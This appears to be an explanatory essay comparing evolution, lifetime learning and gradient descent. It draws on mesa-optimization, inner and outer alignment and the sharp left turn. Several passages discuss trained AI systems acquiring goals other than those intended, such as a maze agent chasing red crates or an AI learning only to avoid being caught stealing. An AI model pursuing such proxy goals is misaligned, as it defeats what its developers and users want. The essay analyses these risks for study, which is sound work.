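# Can Evolution and Gradient Descent Be Compared as Learning Processes?

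## The two learning processes and why people compare them

Natural selection is the change in a population's genes that occurs because some variants leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent is the standard way of training a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. It repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside the network, each in the direction that most reduces the network's measured error. Both processes start with something that performs badly and produce something that performs well after a very large number of small steps, without anyone writing out the finished design. Evolution produced the human brain and gradient descent produced language models, so it is natural to ask whether the brain's history is a guide to the future of language models.

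Two arguments about AI depend on whether evolution and gradient descent are comparable. The first is about values. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet people use contraception and care about music and friends, so a network that developers train towards one target might end up pursuing another. The second is about the "sharp left turn", the conjecture that an AI's capabilities will suddenly generalise widely while its alignment (its tendency to do what people want of it) does not. Evolution built human brains, which learn far faster than evolution does, and civilisation then developed very quickly by evolutionary standards. The argument is that gradient descent may likewise build a faster learner inside a network, and that the AI's capabilities may then grow just as suddenly. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* lays out this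 reasoning and rejects it.

### One step of natural selection

An example of genetic variation is a population of mice in which one in ten carries a gene variant that makes it slightly quicker to freeze when a shadow passes overhead. The variant began as a copying error, or mutation, and sexual reproduction has since shuffled it in among many other genes.

Then each mouse lives its life. Freezing helps on the afternoon when the shadow is a hawk and costs feeding time on the afternoons when it is a cloud. Parasites, cold winters, mates and plain luck all come into it as well. What matters in the end is the number of offspring. Suppose that carriers leave 2.2 on average and the other mice 2.0. Leaving aside the complications of sex, the carriers' share of the next generation is

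$$\frac{0.1 \times 2.2}{0.1 \times 2.2 + 0.9 \times 2.0} \approx 10.9\%$$

and the rise from 10 to 10.9 per cent is the whole update. In general, a variant's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness of the population. Fitness here means the expected number of descendants or gene copies that a variant leaves, summed over everything that happens in a life. The hawk has no term of its own in that formula. It counts only through the total.

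### One step of gradient descent

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A very small one might have a single weight, *w*, and predict the rent of a flat (in hundreds of pounds) by multiplying the number of rooms by *w*. If *w* is currently 3 and the training example is a two-room flat that rents for 10, the network outputs 6, which is 4 too low. The usual measure of error squares this difference, giving 16.

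Next comes the gradient, the slope of the error as *w* changes. For this example it is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising *w* would lower the error. So the training program moves *w* a small way against the slope:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 3 - 0.01 \times (-16) = 3.16$$

where *L* is the error and η, the learning rate, sets how big a step to take. For the same flat the network now gives 6.32, and the squared error has fallen to about 13.5.

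A large language model differs from this toy example mainly in scale. It has billions of weights or more, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slope for all of them together. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the examples are stretches of text, and the error is large when the network gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The program usually averages over a batch of examples before it changes the weights, then continues with the same network on another batch.

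### Learning within a lifetime

A mouse that escapes a hawk may be warier the next day, though its genes have not changed. Within-lifetime learning is change in one animal's brain caused by its own experience. Much of it consists of changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. These strengths are usually compared to the weights in a neural network. Within-lifetime learning is thus a third process to compare with evolution and gradient descent, and much of the dispute is about which two of the three are most alike.

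An experiment on fruit flies separates selection from learning unusually clearly. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) let flies lay eggs on two jellies, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple. For the first three hours, one jelly also contained bitter quinine. After that, neither did, and hours later the experimenters collected eggs from the jelly that had never contained quinine and bred the next generation from them. They switched the bitter fruit every generation, so a fixed taste for orange would have helped a fly's line in one generation and hurt it in the next, while remembering which fruit had been bitter that day helped in every generation.

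From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies showed a marked ability to do this, while flies from populations never exposed to quinine did not. In later tests, the selected flies learned faster and remembered better. The effect carried over to apple and tomato jellies, which the flies' ancestors had never encountered. Without quinine training, the selected flies showed no stronger preference for orange or pineapple than the other flies did.

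These flies can illustrate most of the vocabulary of the debate. Selection is the outer loop, the slow process that sets up a learner, and one fly's few hours on the jellies are the inner loop, the fast learning that follows. The parameters are the fly's synapse strengths. The hyperparameters are the settings fixed before learning starts, which in a network include its architecture (how its parts connect), the learning rate and the training schedule, and in the flies include how quickly an association forms and how long it lasts. The reward function is the rule that turns events into the signal a learner is trained on. In animals it consists of innate drives such as pain and sweetness, and here it is the flies' dislike of quinine. The flies had this dislike at the start, when they laid under 2 per cent of their eggs on the bitter jelly, and it did not change over the experiment. It is also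 an instinct, a behaviour or preference that develops reliably without being learned from its consequences.

Selection acted on the number of eggs a fly got into the next generation, not directly on learning. Better learning was one way to raise that number, but as Mery and Kawecki point out, a fly could also have raised it by laying more eggs on both jellies.

The clearest case of a network with the same two loops is the system described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), which learned to play Capture the Flag, a team game in a 3D world, from the pixels on the screen. The inner loop was reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Rewarding only wins and losses taught the agents nothing, because the signal came too rarely, so each agent had its own internal reward function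 that gave points for events during the game. The outer loop ran over 30 agents at once. An agent whose estimated chance of winning was below 70 per cent copied a better agent's reward function and hyperparameters, then varied them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes the inner loop as maximising internal reward and the outer loop as maximising match wins by adjusting what counts as reward.

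The losing agent also copied the winner's policy (its trained weights), which no fly can do. In the flies, what one generation learned about pineapple was lost when it died. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), which treats selection and machine learning with the same mathematics, describes training methods that do work like the flies. In these methods, an inner loop runs several steps of gradient descent from some starting weights. An outer loop then uses the final performance to improve those starting weights, and the program discards the rest of what the inner loop learned.

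Engineers who build such systems write the nesting as one expression inside another. The version in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, comes to this when slightly simplified:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\arg\min_{\theta_i}\; \mathcal{L}_{\omega}(\theta_i, D_i)\big)$$

For each task *i*, the inner loop finds the weights θ that give the lowest error on that task's data *D*, with the hyperparameters ω held fixed. The outer loop then chooses the ω that produces the learners that do best on test data. Ordinary pretraining has no automatic outer loop. It is one long run of gradient descent, and people choose the settings, sometimes with the help of trial runs. Anyone who wants to fit evolution into this scheme therefore has to decide where it belongs, and may do so without noticing.

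### The exchange between Alexander and Yudkowsky

A 2022 chatroom conversation between Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how easily that happens. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to be lethal. The transcript appeared in January 2023.

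Alexander began with the example of a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". A few people learn only the second lesson, but most acquire a real aversion to stealing that grows into something like ethics. Alexander asked why we should expect an AI that people punish for stealing to learn only to avoid being caught.

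Yudkowsky answered that a child's response to punishment depends heavily on innate machinery. He compared the child to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. Growing a coat in response to cold takes more innate machinery than growing one regardless, and a species without that machinery will not grow one however cold it gets. Similarly, punishment triggers moral development in a creature that already has the machinery for it. Alexander proposed an alternative that relies mostly on general learning. In his account, a five-year-old is so bad at hiding things that it gets caught even when it expects not to, so it learns "never steal" and does not reconsider. Yudkowsky replied that experimental psychology rules this out, and cited the finding that people solve a logic puzzle more easily when it is about catching cheats. That is weak evidence for so firm a conclusion, since people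 might also do better because rules about cheating are more familiar than rules about letters and numbers on cards.

The confusion surfaced when Alexander tried to set evolution aside. He suggested that brains and AIs are both a "blob of compute" with certain structural parameters, into which somebody feeds training data, and that whatever evolution did is already in those parameters. He expected that if an engineer built a blob with the size and structural parameters of a brain and fed it a child's experience, it would learn "don't steal", perhaps by definition. Yudkowsky thought it obviously would not. In his view, millions of generations of selection had produced a small set of innate wiring instructions (7.5 megabytes, on his estimate), which then did its own learning on terabytes of experience. He thought that running gradient descent on a brain-sized network with the same experience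 was a very different process: "That dataset ain't even formatted right for gradient descent."

Alexander reread this and concluded that he had conflated evolutionary learning with childhood learning. He now said that in humans the two happen at different times and through different algorithms, whereas in AIs both happen in the same step through the same algorithm. He asked whether this explained his confusion. "It would produce that confusion, yes," Yudkowsky wrote, adding that he did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) to come entirely from systems that learn this way.

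Yudkowsky agreed that mixing up the two kinds of learning would produce the confusion, but he did not show that Alexander's original question mixed them up. Alexander had stipulated the same structural parameters. If those include the brain's learning rules and innate drives, Alexander's "yes" looks close to right, and Yudkowsky had answered a different question, about ordinary gradient descent on a large network.

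A language model usually starts pretraining with random weights, so anything in it resembling an instinct has to come from the same updates that teach it vocabulary. But people choose the architecture and the measure of error before the first update, so one objection is that the engineers play evolution's part. Alexander himself later matched the levels this way in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*.

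### Three positions and four checks

Some people think evolution is a good model of training because both are outer loops that optimize a simple score and can produce a mind that nobody designed. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* defends the comparison by arguing that human evolution is the "only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence".

Others think within-lifetime learning is the better model because training changes weights in response to particular experiences, much as a brain changes its synapses. Steven Byrnes, answering a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), described evolution as a higher-level search that mostly designs the learning algorithm, including the brain's architecture and reward function.

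Still others think neither comparison adds much once researchers can study training directly. A developer can change the data, retrain the model and test the result, which nobody can do with human evolution. On this view, an analogy therefore deserves weight only where such evidence is unavailable.

It is possible to hold more than one of these, depending on the claim at issue. Byrnes, for instance, is happy to use evolution as an illustration that a system trained on a reward function need not adopt that reward as its goal, though he thinks other examples would serve as well. Charlie Steiner, answering the same question, thought that evolution might become the better comparison for future systems that do a lot of learning how to learn. The model that a person prefers in general therefore decides rather little. An argument that goes from evolution to machines has to survive four checks on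 its own account:

1. Correspondence. Which process in nature stands for which process in the machine, and does the argument keep to that pairing all the way through?
2. Speed. When one process is said to be faster, is the unit a year, a generation, an update or an amount of data?
3. Update. What does a single step respond to? For the mice it was the number of offspring at the end of a life, and for the toy network it was the rent of one flat.
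4. Inheritance. What does each round pass on to the next? A young mouse gets its parents' genes and none of their synapse strengths, while a network at its thousandth update starts from every weight that the first 999 left behind.

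## Deciding which process in nature corresponds to machine training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares the training of a network to natural selection, so a human being corresponds to a trained model. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) instead compares training to the learning that one brain does in a lifetime, and natural selection to the engineers who write the training code. We call the first pairing evolution-as-training and the second evolution-as-engineering.

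| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | Training a network | Engineers' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Gene frequencies in a population | Synapse strengths in one brain | Weights of one network | Code for the architecture, learning rule and reward |
| Signal | Number of descendants | Innate drives such as pain and sweetness, and failed predictions | Measured error or reward | Test results, compared with what the engineers want |
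| Who sets the signal | Nobody | The genome, and so past selection | The engineers | The engineers and their employers |
| What persists afterwards | Genes, but nothing that a brain learned | The contents of the brain, until death | The weights, which people can copy | Code, data and published ideas |
| Counterpart in evolution-as-training | Training | What the trained model does when it runs | Natural selection | None |
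| Counterpart in evolution-as-engineering | Engineers' work | Training | Learning in one lifetime | Natural selection |

Engineers choose the reward used in machine training, but nobody chose fitness as a target (see the row on who sets the signal). If training is compared to evolution, the engineers therefore have no counterpart in nature.

### Evolution as training

Hubinger and colleagues wanted a way to discuss the possibility that training produces a network with its own objective. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search. The person who designed the cap was an optimizer, and so is gradient descent, because it searches through possible weights. They call gradient descent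 the base optimizer and the score it uses the base objective.

Most trained networks may be just large collections of rules that happen to work, but a network could also contain a search of its own, such as a planner that predicts where several moves would lead and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* being their opposite of *meta*) and the goal of its search the mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify this goal. Training favours networks that score well, and networks with quite different mesa-objectives may score equally well on the training examples.

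"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as an illustration. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and the base objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the gene copies that an organism's relatives pass on. A plant follows rules that evolved through selection. People make plans, which lets them do things that were never subject to selection, such as building computers. The goals they plan for, called mesa-objectives, differ from fitness, as the use of contraception shows.

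A small model gives their reason for expecting training to produce mesa-optimizers at all. Suppose that an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which calls for different behaviour. Training supplies a total of *P* bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of that total. What remains goes into ready-made rules, and training has to spread it over all *N* situations, whereas the network's own search is available in full each time. The optimization that reaches any one situation is therefore

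$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If each extra bit of search takes more training than the one before, this sum is largest where the next bit would take *N* bits of training. With *f*(*x*) = *x*², for example, the best *x* is *N*/2 (provided *P* is large enough to allow it), so an environment ten times as varied favours a network that does ten times as much searching. Hubinger and colleagues use the model to explain why plants behave simply and animals with nervous systems need not. They also say that many of its assumptions are questionable. An obvious example is the assumption that no rule helps in more than one situation.

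They are just as cautious about the comparison with evolution, which they "do not expect" to "live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. The analogy is probably good enough for that modest use. Selection favored organisms based only on results, and some of those organisms now pursue other things. This single case shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how common it is.

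Hubinger and colleagues also point out a difference that weakens their own illustration. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly. They call this an information funnel. It favors compact designs, and a general search procedure can be more compact than a long list of rules. Gradient descent sets the weights directly. In this respect at least, evolution was more likely than ordinary training to produce a mesa-optimizer.

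### Evolution as engineering

Byrnes starts from the same two layers. He calls them the outer and inner algorithms: natural selection and the brain in one case, and in the other, gradient descent and the program that it trains to play Pac-Man. Byrnes thinks that this resemblance tempts people into a forecast of how AGI will arrive. He breaks the forecast into three conditions:

- An automated outer algorithm searches for an inner algorithm.
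- The search does most of the real design work, and people who inspect the result cannot tell how it works or why it learns anything.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI all by itself. It can handle a hard new question while the outer algorithm is switched off, just as a person can answer one without waiting for selection to produce cleverer descendants.

He claims that no AGI will meet all three, but accepts that one might meet two. An outer search might tune the learning rate and the number of layers in code that people wrote and understand, and he expects something like that to happen. Or the outer algorithm might have to keep running while the system thinks. He considers this likely because he thinks human learning works this way, with the brain changing its synapses in the middle of a problem and the later steps depending on those changes. In either case, he prefers to compare the genome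 with the code repository, a lifetime's learning with a training run, and an adult's way of thinking and acting with the trained agent.

One of his three arguments is from precedent. People who wanted flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested machines, rather than breeding them over many generations. Likewise, he wrote, people had directly invented every learning algorithm that his readers had heard of. He thinks this is because automated search is good at finding programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for anyone to write. An image classifier is such a program, since it runs thousands of times a second and has to capture everything about how trucks look. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may occupy a supercomputer for weeks in a single run, and the principles behind it are few and simple.

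Another argument is that each trial would take too long. If the outer search restarts the learner from nothing after every edit, as evolution does with each newborn, the learner has to learn everything again before anyone can score it. Byrnes guessed that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months for this, and perhaps more than a year. A search with only dozens of results can choose settings but can hardly design a new kind of learner. Engineers would also examine each result and run smaller tests instead of just waiting for the search. They could save time by carrying the learner's knowledge over from one version to the next, but they would have to design the format that holds the knowledge themselves.

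That leaves a system that finishes training with a lot of knowledge and can keep extending it unaided. Byrnes says that the evolution analogy would plausibly hold for such a system, and that his case-by-case argument is weakest here. He has two doubts about such a system. First, a network that already knows the contents of a biology textbook gains little from being able to learn them, so it is hard to train for knowledge and for learning at once. Second, the system would need two unrelated ways of doing the same difficult job, with gradient descent storing knowledge in the weights and the trained network storing it in activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs.

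His last argument is that, because most neural networks mainly multiply matrices, a sorting procedure or a memory that training has to build out of matrix multiplications will run much more slowly than ordinary code for the same job. He estimated the slowdown at orders of magnitude, and one commenter expected well under tenfold if engineers choose an architecture that suits the hardware, but neither had measured it.

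The longest exchange in the comments was about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was capable of in-context learning: it could read a few examples of a task in its input and then do the task, with no change to its weights. A commenter considered this a learning algorithm that an automated search had found, contrary to Byrnes's precedent. Byrnes replied that such learning is limited. Someone who takes a job repairing bicycles learns thousands of connected facts about chains and gears, and he doubted that activations could hold so much in a usable form. The commenter suggested an external memory that the system could read and write. They agreed that the crux was whether a capable general system could do without editing its own weights after training. GPT-3 could not settle that in 2021, and Byrnes's doubts about activations concerned a model of that period.

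Another commenter defended the comparison between evolution and training without relying on fixed weights. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning and natural selection are alike because both shape the large-scale organisation of what they produce. Training may devote a network's first few layers to vision and another region to language, much as selection gave the brain its regions. Byrnes replied that, at a guess, the layout of the brain's regions might take hundreds or a few thousand bits to specify, which engineers and an automated search over architectures could supply together.

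Both sides also rely on assumptions about how much people learn during their lifetimes. Byrnes argues that nearly all human knowledge comes from experience, since a genome is far too small to contain it. In his answer to CuriousApe11, he acknowledges another school, in which he includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, that thinks people learn less this way. If that school is right, selection contributed more of what training contributes to a network, which strengthens the case for treating evolution as the counterpart of training.

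### The narrower case about values

Someone who doubts Byrnes's forecast can still use his pairing for the narrower question of what a trained system will come to value. Selection shaped people's values only indirectly, through drives and learning machinery that then interacted with a particular upbringing. If you knew a person's drives, learning machinery and experiences completely, you would learn nothing more about what that person cares about from the history of the species. Lifetimes are also much better documented, since billions of people are alive for psychologists to study, whereas our species evolved once, under pressures that nobody recorded.

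The gap between fitness and human values may also be a poor guide to machine training for a more specific reason. As Hubinger and colleagues observe, early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA exists. For people to care about their genes as such, the genome would have had to supply the whole concept. Selection can favour a variant only if some individuals have it, and presumably nobody in the Pleistocene had the concept of gene frequency they would have needed in order to care about it. By contrast, a network rewarded for reaching doors encounters doors during training, so it could learn the concept from its inputs.

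This seems right, but it supports less optimism than one might think. The billions of lives share almost the same set of drives, so they are good evidence about how experience changes values but rather weak evidence about what a different reward function would do. It is also unclear what the target of human learning is. If the target is whatever the drives reward, people miss that target too. Most people would refuse a device that kept the brain's reward system fully active if using it meant a child would die. Someone who learned to love a child through rewarding experiences values the child, and gives up the reward when the two conflict. Byrnes himself expected very difficult problems with learned objectives however AGI comes about.

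### One agent under both pairings

Suppose a developer wants an agent that gets out of mazes, so she rewards it for reaching a door. In the training mazes, every door is red and leads outside. She then puts the trained agent in a new maze with blue doors, red crates, and a broom cupboard whose door leads nowhere. The red doors come from Hubinger and colleagues, and the cupboard is an addition. What can we infer about this agent from the fact that many people choose to remain childless?

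In evolution-as-training, fitness corresponds to the reward for doors, and a person to the trained agent. People came to want things that correlated with fitness in their ancestors' surroundings, and they still want those things now that they no longer correlate with it. We would therefore expect the agent to head for the red crates, since redness correlated with reward in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this an inner alignment problem, a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Rewriting the reward would not fix it, because the reward for doors was already what the developer intended. The developer needs blue doors in the training mazes, or some way to look inside the network.

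Evolution-as-engineering explains the same fact differently. Fitness now corresponds to the developer's aim of getting the agent out, the reward for doors corresponds to innate drives, and training corresponds to one person's life. People who remain childless may be faithfully following what their drives and experiences taught them, but the drives themselves failed to match fitness. We would therefore expect the agent to walk into the broom cupboard, collecting its reward and getting no nearer to the exit. This is an outer alignment problem, a gap between the base objective and what the programmer intended, and the developer should rewrite the reward.

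Under evolution-as-engineering, childlessness is not evidence about whether the agent prefers red crates or blue doors. The relevant evidence would be how individual people form tastes. For example, a man who began going to a café for its excellent coffee may keep going after the coffee gets worse because he has become fond of the place. That would again suggest that the agent prefers the crates. The pairing therefore determines which facts about humans count as evidence, but the answer may still be unwelcome. Because this agent is so small, the developer could also run it and observe its behavior.

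### Do people still write the learning algorithms?

Byrnes's precedent argument relies on the historical record, which has changed since he made it. Even in 2021, a commenter accused him of ignoring the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Byrnes replied that the lesson counts against writing down facts by hand, such as the value of a queen in chess, and that its success stories are learning algorithms that people wrote.

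The commenter also cited a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and others that arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects its forecast of future reward at each step, using the forecast it makes one step later. Byrnes's reply fits this case well. He calculated that the search chose at most 104 bits of information, which had to be placed inside thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also deliberately built a search space that included the known method.

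Byrnes's broader claim was already too strong. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had described a search that found a whole update rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. The search used only toy environments, yet the rule achieved what they called non-trivial performance on Atari games. Byrnes's narrower claim, that any exceptions had not led to state-of-the-art results, was still reasonable a year later. According to *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), many attempts to find general algorithms this way had failed to beat handmade ones. That paper's own method did reach the state of the art, but it searched for only one function within a template that people had devised and proved sound.

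The fallback failed when Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, published a learning rule called DiscoRL. They replaced the equations that normally tell an agent how to learn with a neural network, the meta-network. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, describes it as a teacher that takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. The meta-network begins with random weights, so at first it teaches nothing useful. Many agents learn under it at once, each in its own environment. From their performance, the system estimates a meta-gradient, the direction in which to change the meta-network so that agents taught by it would do better. The meta-network is then updated and the cycle repeats.

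The researchers discovered one version of the rule using 57 Atari games, then tested it on two other collections of games that they had not used for discovery. They added both collections to the discovery stage to produce a second version, and tested the two versions on three further games. They report that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them on a number of benchmarks, and that it improved as they added environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), which starts from the second version, likewise describes it as matching or surpassing human-designed rules on Atari, Procgen and Crafter. Of these, only Crafter was not used to discover the second version.

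So it is no longer true that people write all the learning algorithms worth using. DiscoRL also comes closer than its predecessors to Byrnes's second condition, under which the search designs the algorithm and people are left puzzled by the result. The agents make some predictions whose meaning nobody specified, and the researchers had to investigate afterwards what they meant. Some turned out to be predictions of large rewards, or of how random the agent's choices would soon become. Still, people designed the arrangement of agents and teacher, picked the games, and used the games' rewards. Gaspard has tried replacing the games with sixteen randomly generated environments, but it remains unclear whether this can produce a competitive rule.

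The argument about slow trials has held up better. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes language-model agents that propose, implement and test reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. Every candidate needs a full training run, and the compute required limits how many the agents can try, which is the constraint Byrnes had in mind. Oh and colleagues worked with games, which take little compute. They report that their rule also works for agents much larger than those used to find it, so a search need not run at full size, and a meta-gradient carries more information than one score per trial. For optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) raises the related worry that a rule found on small models may not transfer to full-scale training.

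Automated search doesn't have to produce something mysterious, either. *Navigating LLM Valley* gives the example of Lion, an optimizer found by searching over symbolic formulas and short enough for a person to read. Lion is a counterexample to the claim that people invent all learning algorithms, and it also fails Byrnes's second condition, because people can see how it works.

None of this makes ordinary training more like natural selection. In DiscoRL, the search for a learning rule corresponds to selection because it does a job that engineers used to do. An agent's training under the finished rule still corresponds to a lifetime. Byrnes's premise is weaker than it was in 2021, but his pairing of ordinary training with a lifetime is about as strong as before. The likeness between DiscoRL's search and selection is incomplete, since selection shaped the drives as well as the learning rule,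 and DiscoRL takes its rewards from the games. Other systems do search for rewards. The Capture the Flag agents had evolved rewards, and *AutoSOTA* (2026) cites Eureka, in which a language model writes reward functions that outperform human-written ones. *AutoSOTA* adds that systems which optimize code typically work in tidy test environments or on a single module.

In an answer to CuriousApe11, Charlie Steiner suggests that evolution may be the better comparison if future systems do a lot of meta-learning. The choice depends on which loop "training" refers to. If developers some day use the word for a process that designs the learner, selection will be its natural counterpart. Steiner also thinks that neither evolution nor human learning is a great analogy for systems that change their own architecture in a way that resembles deliberate engineering. Language-model agents that write and test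 training algorithms are already a step toward such systems, though they write the algorithms for other models.

### Keeping to one pairing

The choice of pairing matters more for some inferences than for others. Comparisons between evolution and AI can concern the outer algorithm that does the designing, the inner algorithm it produces, or the effects on the world. The argument that general intelligence cannot be impossibly hard to find, because blind selection found it, is about the outer algorithm. A comparison of brain size with network size is about the inner one. A claim that AI will transform the economy as abruptly as humans transformed the planet is about effects. That claim needs further premises about what intelligence does once it exists, whichever pairing one adopts.

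A commenter on Byrnes's post drew a similar distinction, arguing that evolution is a good analogy for how a trained system can end up with the wrong objective but a poor one for how people will build AGI. Byrnes replied that his post was only about how people will build AGI. Hubinger and colleagues used evolution mainly to illustrate a possible failure, so they and Byrnes disagree less than the table suggests.

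An argument can still go wrong if the natural process that corresponds to training changes partway through. Suppose someone reasons that people ignore fitness, so trained agents will ignore their reward, and that people form their values in childhood, so an agent's values will be fixed early in training. A whole human life corresponds to the behaviour of a finished model in the first inference but to the training run in the second. Either inference might be correct, but one argument cannot use both unless something other than the analogy connects them.

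## Measuring how fast each process learns

Nearly everyone who compares evolution with gradient descent describes evolution as slow. "Slow" could mean that it takes a long time, makes few updates, gains little information from each update, or uses a lot of computation. These measures can rank two learners differently. A language model learns a large vocabulary in weeks while a child needs years, but the child hears only a small fraction of the words the model reads.

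The table compares natural selection with one human life and a hypothetical but realistic pretraining run, in which a network with 70 billion weights trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million.

| Measure | Natural selection | One human life | Pretraining example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | About 50,000 years for one helpful human mutation to spread | Decades | About 18 days |
| Updates | About 100 million since animals first had brains | No agreed way to count | 1 million |
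| Information per update | Disputed: from well under 1 bit to about 10,000 | No agreed estimate | At most about 1.1 million bits on average |
| Computation | About $10^{41}$ operations | About $10^{24}$ | About $6 \times 10^{24}$ |

### Clock time

Suppose that a mutation appears in one member of a population of 10,000, and that each copy raises its carrier's fitness by 1 per cent. People have two copies of most genes, so the mutation starts as one gene copy among 20,000. While it is rare, its share grows by about 1 per cent per generation. Growth slows once the mutation is common, because few rivals remain for it to displace. If *p* is its share and *s* its advantage, the change per generation is about *sp*(1 − *p*). Adding up the generations from the first copy to the point where only one rival copy remains gives

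$$t \approx \frac{2}{s}\ln(2N) = \frac{2}{0.01} \times \ln(20{,}000) \approx 1{,}980 \text{ generations}$$

With 25 years to a generation, that is about 50,000 years. Biologists call the end point fixation.

The formula applies only to mutations that survive, and most do not. A new mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading, because its first carrier may die childless through bad luck. But many variants can spread at once, and selection works much faster when it is strong and the useful variants are already common. Mery and Kawecki's fruit flies became noticeably better learners in only about fifteen generations.

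Clock time depends heavily on how long a generation lasts. A microbe that divides every half hour goes through 1,980 generations in about six weeks. The pretraining example would take about 18 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, and twice as long on half as many chips. These times don't show whether selection or gradient descent makes better use of its experience. Clock time is the right measure for other questions, such as how long people would have to react to a change in what AI can do.

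### Number of updates

Training a language model on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million takes one million weight updates. The closest equivalent to an update in natural selection is a generation. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations in the half billion years since brains began to evolve. By this count, the human brain is the product of about a hundred times as many updates as the language model.

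The answer depends on when we start counting generations. The human brain has been growing rapidly for only about 2 million years, or some 80,000 generations, which is fewer than the million updates in the training run. The network's count is also partly arbitrary, since halving the batch size doubles the number of updates from the same text. Learning within a lifetime has no obvious unit, because synapses change continually and at different rates. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* relies on a ratio between steps of lifetime learning and steps of selection, so it has to assume a unit.

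### What selection can store in one generation

If one animal in 16 has a useful variant and its descendants take over the population, selection has halved the possibilities four times, which is a gain of 4 bits. Several biologists have estimated how many bits a species can gain this way in a generation, and their estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

The starting point is a 1957 calculation by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. For a better variant to replace a worse one, animals with the worse one must die early or fail to breed. Haldane found that a typical replacement requires about 30 times as many of these losses as there are animals in the population, almost regardless of how strong the advantage is. A species that can lose a tenth of its members this way in each generation therefore needs about 300 generations per replacement. The essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution* traces his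 argument to the difficulty breeders have in selecting for every quality they want at once. The calculation assumes that each loss counts towards only one replacement.

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, found that the rate at which a species gains information, measured in bits, is proportional to the fitness it loses while better variants replace worse ones. With his estimate of that loss, animals would have gained about 10<sup>8</sup> bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago, or about one bit per generation over Worden's 100 million generations.

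Worden himself first published a limit in 1995. If each pair of parents has *n* offspring on average, his limit is

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{n}{2}\right) \text{ bits per generation}$$

Four offspring per pair allow one bit, and 16 allow three. The limit applies to the whole species over the long run, and all its traits share it. Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than one split evenly between blue and brown. He argues that the limit holds with or without sexual reproduction, though he concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous.

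Actual rates may be far lower. Worden gives the example of a fish evolving an electric sense that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The chance of a fish having all 40 bits right by luck is about one in a trillion, so he supposes that the sense evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. When a stage begins, one fish in 16 has the right combination by chance. The descendants of these fish take about 130 generations to make up half the population, and then the next stage can start. The whole sense takes about 1,300 generations to evolve, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation.

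#### MacKay's argument about sex

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999 and repeated it in a 2003 textbook chapter called "Why have sex?". His model treats a genome as a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness as the number of good bits. In every generation the population doubles, then the less fit half dies.

Suppose *G* = 10,000 and every bit is set at random. Animals then have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. After the worse half dies, the survivors average about 5,040. If they reproduce sexually, each child gets a mixture of two parents' bits, so the children also average about 5,040 and vary almost as much as the previous generation. Selection can then gain nearly 40 more. In general, the gain per generation is on the order of √*G*. Without sex, a child cannot combine good bits from two parents. The population soon consists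 of copies of a few successful genomes, so new variation has to come from mutation. MacKay found that the gain in this case is at most roughly one bit per generation.

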